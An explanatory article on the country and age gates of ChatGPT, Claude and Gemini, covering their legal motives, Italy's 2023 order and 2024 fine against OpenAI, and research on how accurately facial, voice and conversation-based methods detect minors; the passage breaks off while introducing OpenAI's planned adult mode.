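# Country and age gates on widely used AI systems, and what they cannot control

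## What are country and age gates, and what other safeguards surround an AI system?

Country gates and age gates are rules that companies use to decide who may use an AI system and which version each user gets. A country gate allows or blocks users, or turns a feature on or off, based on the country they appear to be in. An age gate blocks users, or changes what they get, based on their stated, estimated or verified age. Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have both. An adult in a supported country can usually start a conversation without further checks on who they are or why they want to use the system.

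Other safeguards apply once the conversation has begun. Unlike the gates, they deal with what the system does.

### The checks in order

When a person opens ChatGPT in a web browser, the service first has to infer their country, for instance from the internet connection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* leaves out China, Russia and Iran, and anyone who uses the service from an unlisted place risks losing their account. Each company draws up its own list. The one in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* is shorter, so in mid-2026 a person in Ethiopia or Myanmar could open ChatGPT but not Claude. Anthropic has also asked for a phone number from a supported location at login, according to its help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. With a geoblock, a company instead applies a country gate to a single feature or output and leaves the rest of the service open.

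OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to be at least 13, or the minimum age at which their country lets them consent to the service. Users under 18 also need a parent's or guardian's permission. Anthropic asks new users to confirm that they are 18 or over. At this stage, the company's only evidence of age is the user's own answer.

The person may then need an account, or a paid subscription for some features. ChatGPT does not always require either. OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* explains that people in supported countries, including those in Europe and the UK, can use the service before they create an account, although some may have to log in first, depending on their location or network. Visitors who have not logged in can hold only one conversation at a time and cannot save it, and they have no account to which OpenAI could attach a birth date. When the company introduced this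 access in 2024, it tightened content controls instead. Willison's blog post on the launch, *OpenAI*, quotes the company's promise to block prompts and answers "in a wider range of categories". Payment is mostly a commercial condition, but a subscriber gives the company a valid payment method, which is better evidence of identity than an email address.

The model itself may also decline a request, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. This trained refusal can fail if a user finds a wording that gets around it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes resistance to malicious users among the properties that developers should test before they release a model.

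If the model does produce an answer, an output filter may still stop it. The filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that classifies the text or image and blocks anything in a forbidden category. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing a model both with and without such safeguards. The results can differ a good deal, since a model that readily gives dangerous answers may look safe behind a good filter.

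Companies also monitor past conversations for misuse. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may use conversations it has flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic may also ban accounts for repeated violations of its policies. A second purpose of monitoring is to discover what the system does in ordinary use. Shevlane and colleagues held that nobody can fully anticipate this before release, because users find new applications and new ways of prompting. They wanted developers to watch inputs and outputs, collect incident reports and use the findings to design new tests.

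In practice, the order is less fixed, because age checks can recur long after sign-up. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 20, 2026), OpenAI announced that it was introducing software to identify accounts on its consumer plans that probably belong to people under 18. An account treated as an adult's for months can therefore be reclassified as a teenager's. Anthropic also looks for signs of minors among existing users. Both companies now base part of their age gate on information they gather while people use the service.

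### Controls on users and controls on behaviour

Some safeguards depend on the user's country, age, account status or payment. Others, called behaviour-level controls, limit what the system does in response to users, such as agreeing with a delusion or undressing a person in a photograph. These controls include refusals, output filters and disabled features. Monitoring can support both kinds of safeguard, because a company that finds a problem can ban the user or retrain the model.

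*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper by researchers at German universities and institutes, makes a similar distinction for online services in general. To keep children away from harmful material, a service has to classify both its users and its content, then match one to the other. The two classification tasks use separate technology, and even a perfect classification of users would not identify which content is harmful.

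The word *gate* fits only the controls on who gets in. A gate applies a rule based on a fact about the person, regardless of what they go on to ask, whereas a refusal or a filter depends on the request or the output. The two can overlap when an age gate determines which behaviour-level controls apply to an account, for example by admitting a 15-year-old with stricter filters. This is still a gate because the user's age group triggers the change, not the particular request. Trusted access, in which a provider releases a risky capability only to people or organisations it has vetted, also depends on who the user is, but it requires a much closer check.

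Country and age gates are *coarse*, meaning that they sort people into a few large groups regardless of what the system does in a given conversation. For ChatGPT the groups are people outside the listed countries, children below the minimum age, teenagers and adults. A nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal and a suicidal adult who asks the same question are both in the adult group. An age gate that got everyone's age right would be just as coarse, because it would still put these two people in the same group.

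### Forms of age assurance

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age band. The methods rely on different evidence, so they differ in accuracy and in how much they reveal about the user.

*Self-declaration* means asking for an age or a birth date and believing the answer. Lueks and colleagues mention it only for completeness and leave it out of their analysis because it involves no technical identification of minors. It still belongs on the list because the age gates of ChatGPT and Claude begin with it.

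*Age prediction*, which Lueks and colleagues call age inference, uses a model to infer from account data and behaviour whether a user is likely to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals may include the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. The user does not have to do anything, and may not notice the check until the account changes.

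*Age estimation* uses software to infer a person's age from their face, voice or way of moving, most often from a selfie. It needs no documents, which helps young people who have none, but it requires the user to hand over biometric data.

*Age verification* relies on evidence such as an identity document. The user may photograph a passport or let a phone read its chip, often with a selfie or video to show that the document's owner is present. The user may instead log in to an organisation that has already identified them, such as a bank or a government agency, which then passes on their age. Lueks and colleagues call this relation-based verification. Companies use the term "age verification" more loosely, so a user who has "verified" their age has not necessarily shown anyone a document. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* lists a facial estimate among its "age verification methods", alongside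 an identity document and a digital identity app, and OpenAI's verification may consist of a live selfie alone, depending on the country.

*Parental control and consent* leaves the decision to a parent, who either sets rules beforehand (control) or approves a child's attempt to gain access (consent). For example, parents who manage a child's account through Google's Family Link can turn off access to Gemini for children under 13, or under the age that applies in their country.

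App stores also provide evidence of a user's age. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the information with developers. Claude's mobile app blocks anyone the store has identified as under 18. Anthropic cannot correct a wrong age, so the user has to contact Apple or Google. In a family group, the age may be one that a parent entered when creating the account, so its accuracy depends on what the parent entered.

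Outside companies usually carry out the more demanding checks. OpenAI uses Persona, which deletes the selfie or document within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. Anthropic uses Yoti, which deletes the material as soon as it has checked the user's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. These details come from the companies themselves.

### Access terms of three services

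The table gives the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published for their consumer chatbots. OpenAI has separate terms for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The entries for Gemini come from Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps* and related help pages.

| Service | Minimum age | Declared or checked | Country list | Use without an account | Date |
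|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13, or the local minimum age for consent; parental permission under 18 | Declared, then predicted from account data; selfie or ID check to remove teen protections; compulsory check in some places, including Italy | Yes | Yes, in supported countries, though some users must log in | OpenAI: terms effective January 1, 2026; help pages from 2026 |
| Claude | 18, or the local minimum if higher | Declared at sign-up; check by selfie, ID or identity app if an account shows signs of a minor; app-store age in some US states | Yes | Anthropic may ask for an account | Anthropic: terms effective October 8, 2025; help pages from 2026 |
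| Gemini | 18 for work accounts; under-13s through parent-supervised accounts in some countries | Age held in the Google Account; a parent may have entered it | Yes, for the web app and for the mobile app | Yes, for some features of the web app | Google: undated help pages |

OpenAI and Anthropic treat suspected minors differently. OpenAI keeps the ChatGPT account open but moves it to a version with extra protections, called ChatGPT for Teens. An adult moved there by mistake can stay there or pass an age check to leave. Anthropic disables the Claude account and reinstates it only if the user passes an age check. An adult mistaken for a minor therefore loses some features on ChatGPT but all access to Claude, at least temporarily. A 16-year-old may use ChatGPT with a parent's permission but may not use Claude.

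The two gates can also work together. Google lets children use Gemini through supervised accounts in some countries, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, so a 12-year-old's access depends on both age and country. Country also determines how strict an age check is. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that users in some locations must by law verify their age to keep using the service, and names Italy, where OpenAI has deactivated accounts whose owners missed the deadline. For users aged 13 to 17, a parent or guardian must complete the check that restores a deactivated account, according to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*. Passing this check does not change the age status that ChatGPT uses for its teen protections, so an adult in Italy may prove their age to recover an account and have to prove it again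 because ChatGPT still treats them as a teenager.

### The number of users

A very large number of people pass through the gates. In 2024, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to visitors without accounts, it reported more than 100 million weekly users in 185 countries (*Start Using ChatGPT Instantly*). In 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen weekly users. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on July 28, 2026 that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users. The first two user counts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting large numbers.

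With so many users, even a rare fault affects many people. Suppose, for illustration, that some harmful behaviour affects one user in 100,000 in a given week. That is 1,000 people among 100 million users and 10,000 among a billion, even though the model is no worse. If the rate applies to conversations instead of users, the total also depends on how much people talk to the system. At five conversations per user per week, a fault in one conversation in 100,000 would occur 50,000 times a week among a billion users.

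A gate affects this calculation only by reducing the number of users. If it turned away a tenth of the billion, and everyone were equally at risk, 9,000 people a week would still encounter the fault instead of 10,000. To do better, the gate would have to turn away the people the fault is most likely to hurt.

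## Why do providers and lawmakers check country and age?

Companies check users' country and age mainly because the companies' legal duties depend on both. Asking is also easy, and a company can add a gate without changing the model. However, a person's country is a poor guide to whether a chatbot will harm them, and their age is only a partial one.

### Law, sanctions and the country gate

Regulators have power over a territory, so a company's duties depend on where its users are. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an unusually long reach because it also binds companies outside the Union that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people inside it. But an American company can still largely avoid the GDPR by turning away users in Europe. If one country's regulator objects to a chatbot, the company can withdraw it there and keep offering it elsewhere, as OpenAI did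 in Italy in 2023.

Governments can also ban a foreign system themselves. Italy's data-protection authority has banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the Cross-Border Data Forum, a group that studies international data law, describes the ban as continuing.

Sanctions work by territory too. US law forbids American companies most business with Iran, Cuba and North Korea, and it makes little difference whether the customer is a schoolteacher or a ministry. A company can meet much of this requirement by refusing everyone who appears to be in those countries, whatever they want the chatbot for. Security policy is harder to infer from a provider's country list. OpenAI also leaves out China, which is not under such a broad embargo, so that omission probably rests on a wider judgement about security or on the Chinese government's own rules for chatbots.

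The check itself is almost free, because software infers the country from the connection and the user does not have to fill in anything.

### Child protection and the age gate

Laws on children have long relied on age limits. At a US Senate hearing in September 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn contrasted the internet with the physical world, where a shop may not sell alcohol to a child and a strip club may not let one in. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, asked the senators for proper age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. *Child safety vs privacy*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that her proposal has been gaining support among the public and lawmakers.

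Age limits are a crude way to act on real differences between children and adults, but they give companies and courts a definite line. Even ITIF, a Washington technology think tank that opposes checking every user's age, notes in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that children generally cannot fully grasp long-term consequences until they are about 15 or 16.

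Chatbots may make such a line more attractive, because the older method of regulating content does not suit them. More than 20 US states require age checks on pornographic websites, and most of these laws apply when at least a third of a site's material is pornographic. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) explains that a chatbot has no stock of material to measure, because it generates each answer in response to a question. Since a regulator cannot classify those answers in advance, it can instead require the company to classify its users. This could be one reason age appears so often in the current bills. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots in August 2026, as well as several in Congress. One of the federal bills, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification to enforce the ban.

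Asking for a birth date costs almost nothing, while stricter checks cost more and can exclude adults. Transformer cites a 2024 University of Maryland report that 2.6 million Americans have no government identity document and another 34.5 million have none that is up to date. A company that demanded a valid document from everyone would turn away many adults along with the children, so it has a commercial reason to prefer asking for a birth date.

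### COPPA and the advantage of not knowing

The minimum age of 13 on many American services comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law that restricts the data companies may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Services aimed at children must always comply, but a service for the general public must comply only if its operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13.

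In practice, according to Transformer, companies have been able to treat users as old enough if they tick a box saying they are. Companies have a reason not to look further, because discovering that a user is a child increases their legal risk. If an 11-year-old types in a false birth date and the company accepts it, the company has no actual knowledge that the user is a child and can collect the same data as it would from an adult. If it instead studies the account, finds a lot of talk about fifth-grade homework and concludes that the user is 11, it has to get a parent's consent or stop collecting the data. It has also created a record that a regulator could later use against it.

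The incentive to avoid learning users' ages has limits. A prediction that someone is under 18 does not establish that they are under 13, so the age prediction that OpenAI introduced in 2026 need not trigger COPPA each time it flags an account. OpenAI's decision to introduce it also shows that other pressures can outweigh the advantage of not knowing. Some bills would reduce that advantage. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, for instance, would require companies to block or limit certain features for minors if they can estimate a user's age from behaviour, so a company could no longer defend itself by pointing to the birth date alone.

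Until such a law passes, an age gate based on self-declaration limits a company's liability at very little cost and without any change to the model. The company can show that it set a minimum age and that the child lied about their age.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Italian data-protection authority took a stricter view of a minimum age that nobody checks. Its case against OpenAI began with a bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations on March 20, 2023. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 people in Italy. The authority learned of the bug from press reports and opened an inquiry, which it described in its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

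On March 30 the Italian Data Protection Authority issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023) summarise the four grounds in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false. Finally, OpenAI did not check ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over. The authority thought younger children would receive answers wholly unsuited to their development.

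The order restricted data processing rather than access, but ChatGPT cannot answer anyone without processing what they type. OpenAI therefore blocked users in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). People in France and Germany could still use ChatGPT, although the same GDPR applied there.

On April 11 the authority offered to suspend its order on nine conditions. OpenAI had until April 30 to meet seven of them, which covered privacy notices, the legal basis for training, ways for people to object to the use of their data or have errors corrected, and an age gate. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority's public announcement, described this gate as filtering out minors by the age they entered. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media and submit a plan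 for stronger age verification. By September 30 the new system had to keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent.

The authority was worried about unsuitable answers, and it responded with rules on who could receive them. None of its nine conditions required OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answered children.

The news agency ANSA (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. New users had to give a date of birth. OpenAI refused anyone who gave an age under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. Existing users had to make similar declarations. This was looser than the order's wording, since a 15-year-old could get in by stating that a parent had consented.

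For the stronger check, OpenAI suggested several options, including Italy's public digital identity system, and pointed out that Europe had no agreed standard. The authority left the choice to OpenAI, which chose Yoti, the firm that now checks ages for Anthropic. By November 2023, after a short trial, the methods were a selfie, an identity document or a temporary £0.30 credit card charge. Yoti was to report only the result and a session number to OpenAI. OpenAI set up this system only for users in Italy.

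On November 2, 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for five breaches, including the lack of an age check, and ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI had argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification. The authority based its answer on contract law. OpenAI relied on its contract with each user as the legal basis for providing ChatGPT, and its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Without checking age, the company could not show that a parent had been involved, and so could not show that its contract with a teenager was valid. Setting a minimum age would have helped OpenAI under COPPA, but it counted against the company in Italy because OpenAI had done nothing to enforce it.

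OpenAI challenged the decision, and on March 18, 2026, Rome's court of first instance annulled it on jurisdictional grounds (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals with one lead authority on data processing that affects several member states. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Italian authority formally charged the company. The court held that the Italian authority should then have passed the case to Ireland. The Italian authority had argued that it could still punish breaches completed before February 15, but the judge found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently.

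She did not rule on OpenAI's other objections, including the one about age verification, so her judgment leaves open whether European data-protection law requires a chatbot company to check ages at all. In European Law Blog's *Establish, Then Escape?*, legal scholars dispute her reasoning on jurisdiction. They describe the fine as the only one imposed under the GDPR on the launch of a generative AI system, and they see a gap in enforcement just after a launch, before a company has an establishment in Europe.

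The 2023 order still had practical effects. Cross-Border Data Forum credits it with a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age verification system, all within weeks. This slightly overstates the speed, since the gate OpenAI introduced in April relied on users' own declarations and the Yoti checks came only in the autumn. But the threat of losing a whole country changed the sign-up process quickly, whereas the fine came a year and a half later and the first court to review it overturned it.

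### Late releases in the EU

Legal exposure also affects where companies release a product. Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that Google had not yet given it a data-protection impact assessment, and Bard did not reach the EU until July 13. People in the UK had been able to sign up since March, even though British data-protection law was largely a copy of the GDPR. The UK and Ireland had different regulators, which explains the difference in access that spring better than Bard's risks or the wording of the law.

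A more recent delay affected age prediction, a safety feature. OpenAI announced the feature in January 2026 and said it would reach the EU within weeks, citing regional requirements for the delay. In May, OpenAI was still promising it "soon" in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), without explaining the further delay. For more than three months, a teenager in Paris who had entered a false birth date could lack a protection that OpenAI was already introducing in the United States. If regional requirements were the cause, data protection rules had delayed a child safety measure.

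The inclusion of a country on a release list is therefore weak evidence that a feature is safe there. It shows that the company was willing to accept the legal risk of operating in that country. The company may not have tested whether the feature is safer for Brazilians than for Belgians, and the delay in Europe may be due to paperwork unrelated to the model's answers.

### Are country and age the main controls?

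Providers would reject that description. In its defence to the Italian authority, OpenAI said its safeguards protected every ChatGPT user, whatever their age. It said it had removed hate speech and adult content from the training data, and that experts had tested the models for harmful answers. It had also trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and filtered both prompts and outputs. In its May 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asked European lawmakers to consider requiring all providers to build in measures against unsafe content. It also called for tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

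OpenAI had an interest in making these statements, because the lack of an age check would look less serious if its filters already protected children. The blueprint contains no figures on how many harmful answers each safeguard prevents. Still, the claim is plausible. If OpenAI removed both gates and kept everything else, more people would get in and teenagers would lose their extra protections, but most existing users would notice no change. If it instead kept the gates and removed the refusals and filters, any adult it had already admitted could ask for help with a weapon and would be much more likely to get it.

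Country and age are the main controls in the sense that they determine who may use the system at all. They are also the easiest controls for outsiders to inspect and enforce. An official can see in a minute whether a sign-up page asks for a birth date, but would need to run a large set of test conversations, and repeat them after each update, to find out whether a model reliably refuses to encourage self-harm. In Italy, an order based on data-protection law led to ChatGPT being unavailable nationwide within two days.

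Lawmakers have also begun to regulate how chatbots behave. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. ITIF names eight other states with a similar approach, including New York. Such a requirement can help suicidal adults as much as suicidal minors.

OpenAI's proposals for Europe combine both kinds of control. Providers would predict users' ages and give the more protective version to anyone whose age remained uncertain. A teenager mistaken for an adult would miss those protections, and a correctly identified teenager could still receive a harmful answer if the filters failed.

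## How accurately can a service tell who is under 18?

An age gate can mistake a person under 18 for an adult (a *missed minor*) or an adult for a minor (a *false alarm*). Both mistakes are most likely near the age of 18, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old look, sound and write much alike. Researchers have paid less attention to these mistakes than to the rights of the people being checked. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age assurance for children and found that 52 discussed rights and access, 46 privacy, and 25 accuracy, error and fairness.

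### Choosing a threshold

Age estimation and age prediction usually produce a score, such as an estimated age or the probability that a user is under 18. The company then has to decide which scores to treat as a minor's. Suppose a service has 900 adult users and 100 minors, and its software misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The software flags 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people it flags are adults. Because there are nine times as many adults as minors, even a small error rate among adults produces many false alarms.

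The company can catch more minors by flagging people on weaker evidence, but it will then flag more adults too. The table uses invented figures to show how the same software might perform at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Minors missed | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 70 | 9 | 11% |
| Middle | 12 | 88 | 45 | 34% |
| Strict | 4 | 96 | 135 | 58% |

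Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches eight more minors and flags 90 more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the company does to the people it flags, and a false alarm affects an adult more seriously on Claude than on ChatGPT. A company needs better software or better evidence to miss fewer minors and flag fewer adults at the same time.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Software that classified everyone as an adult would be correct for 90% of these 1,000 users but would miss every minor.

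### Self-declaration and identity documents

Self-declaration reveals little about users, who give only a birth date that may not be real, but it fails whenever a minor enters an earlier birth year. Lueks and colleagues note that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, does not accept self-declaration for pornographic websites, which must use "highly effective" checks.

An identity document records a date of birth, so in principle it works as well for someone a day short of 18 as for a 40-year-old. The check can still fail if the photograph is unreadable, or if the document is false or belongs to someone else. Services often ask for a selfie as well, which guards against the use of someone else's document.

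Identity documents also reveal more than a person's age. OpenAI says users may cover the document number but must leave their full name, date of birth and photograph visible. A person who wants to show only that they are over 18 therefore has to tell the checking firm who they are. Lueks and colleagues conclude that demanding documents for every online service would usually be disproportionate under European data-protection rules, although access to adult content can justify a stricter check.

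How long the checking firm keeps the material also matters. *Private, effective age verification is possible*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, quotes a warning from the preliminary findings of an Australian government trial that some firms were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age. Such tools require the firm to keep records it could otherwise delete.

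### Facial estimation

Facial estimation software learns how faces change with age from photographs of people whose ages are known, and uses this to estimate the age of a new face. NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs a continuing test of such software that is open to developers worldwide. One measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and real age. The most accurate software in an earlier NIST study, in 2014, had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. NIST published the first results of the current test in May 2024. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports errors of 2.5 to 5.2 years in the part on child safety, which covers ages 13 to 16. An error of that size can easily cause the software to mistake a 17-year-old for an adult, though it hardly matters for a 40-year-old.

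NIST also tests a stricter rule, Challenge 25, named after British shops' practice of asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The test measures how reliably the software flags people close to 17 for a further check, according to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*. A false positive is a person of about that age whom the software estimates to be at least 25. In the first results, the false positive rate on application photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%. By May 15, 2026, the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

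This is a large improvement, but the low rate depends on a margin of seven years. Anyone the software estimates to be under 25 has to prove their age in another way, and that will include most adults between 18 and 24. The error rate also depends on the quality of the picture. NIST also uses photographs from border crossings, which it describes as small webcam images, often badly lit or taken at an angle. The lowest false positive rate on these in 2024 was 13.0%, nearly three times the lowest rate on application photographs. A selfie taken in poor light may be more like the border photographs.

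The Australian trial covered more kinds of age assurance. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* describes a test of more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors and calls age assurance effective, practical and achievable. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) draws on more than 27,000 facial image tests, most of them on school students. The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Persona and Yoti, which check ages for OpenAI and Anthropic, both took part.

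The averages across vendors were much worse. At a gate meant to admit people aged 16 and over, software from six vendors wrongly passed 38% of 13-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 73% of 15-year-olds. It also turned away 14% of 16-year-olds and 9% of 17-year-olds, although the accompanying text gives 8.5% and 2.6%. The testers had left out two vendors whose results at this gate were consistently poor. Since most 14-year-olds passed, the software seems to have overestimated teenagers' ages more often than it underestimated them. If it does the same at 18, a gate that uses its estimates unadjusted would admit many 16- and 17-year-olds.

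Age Check Certification Scheme, the British firm that ran the trial, considers it a mistake to use estimation in that way and recommends a buffer on either side of the age limit. For example, a service for adults could admit people whose estimated age is 21 or over, refuse those estimated at under 15, and send everyone in between to a second check, such as an identity document. In the trial, the software very rarely estimated a minor's age as high as 21 or 22. With a buffer, the software mainly spares older adults from showing a document, and most people aged 18 to 20 would still have to show one.

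Some companies in the trial did not know how to set such a buffer. The testers also found more false positives among people with darker skin, so a single threshold may not protect all teenagers equally. Despite these errors, the software has the advantage of letting users stay anonymous, because it checks their face without requiring a name. Most of the vendors kept no images after the check.

### Voice estimation

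Young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing, so their voices are an obvious source of evidence about their age. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models that accept audio could use this evidence. They gave models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 and 250 children aged about 8 to 11. For each recording, they asked three questions, three times each: whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. Every child was under 13, so any "yes" was wrong.

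The models judged children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the recordings. The same OpenAI model had both the lowest rate, with 30-second clips, and the highest, with 6-second clips. Stewart and colleagues set their own maximum acceptable rate of 5% because no regulation gives one. Only 3 of the 12 combinations of model and recording conditions met it.

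The sound of a voice gave the models some evidence of age. When Google's and OpenAI's models received transcripts of the 30-second clips instead of the audio, each classified the 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13 more than half the time. Many voice products still convert speech to text before the model receives it, which removes this evidence.

A company also has to decide what to do when the model gives no answer. OpenAI's model refused or failed to answer so often on the 6-second clips that its error rate depended mostly on this decision. The rate would fall from 42.5% to 14.7% if the product treated every non-answer as a child, and rise to 80.1% if it treated every one as an adult. A published error rate therefore means little unless the company explains how it counted non-answers.

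Two faults in the test would have been hard to notice in a working product. A software library garbled the recordings sent to Google's model, which still returned confident estimates averaging 37 years for children whose average age was 7. OpenAI then retired the model being tested, and its replacement refused every question about whether a speaker was over 13 or 18. Stewart and colleagues conclude that a safety check of this kind applies only to one version of a system on one date. The error rate fell below 3% in 10 of the 12 combinations when they counted a speaker as over 13 only if the model's yes-or-no answer and its numerical estimate agreed.

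The children in this experiment were far younger than 18, so the results do not show how well a model can separate 17-year-olds from adults. Software built for the task might also do better, although the Age Check Certification Scheme found that voice estimation was at an early stage of development. The experiment also exposed a privacy risk, because one platform kept the children's recordings by default. The researchers discovered this only when they inspected the platform's storage, and they then had the recordings deleted.

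### Inferring age from conversation

A chatbot company can also look for clues in what people write. A user who complains that they have a maths test on Monday and that a parent has taken away their phone is probably at school, but a mother may mention the same test because her son is taking it. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that has to connect each clue to the person speaking and quote the words that support its conclusion. It uses one of Google's smaller language models and has no information about the account.

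The researchers tested the system on Chinese conversations that they had generated with software, partly from anonymised requests for psychological help and partly from school and adult course material. They reserved 1,665 of the 8,328 conversations for the final test. Half of these represented minors, and none directly stated the speaker's age or stage of life. The system caught 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it flagged were minors. The same language model with a simpler prompt caught 88%, but only 83% of those it flagged were minors.

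On a chatbot with far more adults than minors, a larger share of the flagged users would be adults. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flags about 6% of adults as minors. In the hypothetical population of 900 adults and 100 minors, it would flag 90 minors and about 56 adults, so adults would make up 38% of those flagged instead of 6%.

People find the task difficult too. Zhang and colleagues asked 50 adults to classify 40 of the conversations, weighted towards hard cases. The adults were right 72.6% of the time on average, but only 54.8% on the conversations chosen as borderline. Those conversations may not contain enough information to tell the user's age. Real teenagers may also give fewer clues than artificial ones, so the 90% figure needs to be confirmed on a live service.

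When a company estimates age from conversations, the user does not have to show a face or a document, but the company has to search private conversations, including those about mental health. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the estimate alone for automatic decisions with serious consequences.

### OpenAI's age prediction

Besides the signals described earlier, OpenAI's software uses the user's stated age and changes in their ChatGPT activity over time. It can treat a user as under 18 even if the birth date they gave makes them an adult.

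OpenAI said when it introduced the system that ChatGPT applies the teen protections if the software is unsure or has too little information. Zhang and colleagues' system instead treats a speaker as an adult when the evidence is insufficient. OpenAI's choice should reduce the number of missed minors, but it puts more adults in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from such adults, some of whom objected to sending a selfie to correct the system's mistake. These complaints show that the software misclassifies some adults, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

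An adult who appeals and passes Persona's selfie or document check leaves the teen version, and OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. A selfie is easier, but it is subject to the errors of facial age estimation. Someone who has just turned 18 may need a document, and a 17-year-old who was correctly flagged could pass by mistake.

OpenAI's announcement and current help page do not state how often age prediction misses minors or mistakes adults for minors. The help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, published an outside test on October 7, 2026, as part of a wider audit of ChatGPT for Teens. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, testers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned middle school, puberty and homework, and in some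 prompts said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated ages, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

The test does not show how often the software misses ordinary teenagers, because the testers were imitating them and a week may be too short for signals that depend on long-term use. But a user directly stating that they are 13 is about the clearest evidence a conversation can provide. If the software needs more than a week to act on it, a child with a new account and a false birth date can go without the teen protections during that time.

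### The planned "adult mode"

OpenAI intended to rely on age prediction for a feature with much higher stakes: erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT. Sam Altman announced the feature on X in October 2025. He said OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out, and presented the change as a way to "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch the feature, which became known as adult mode, in December 2025, then moved the date to the first quarter of 2026.

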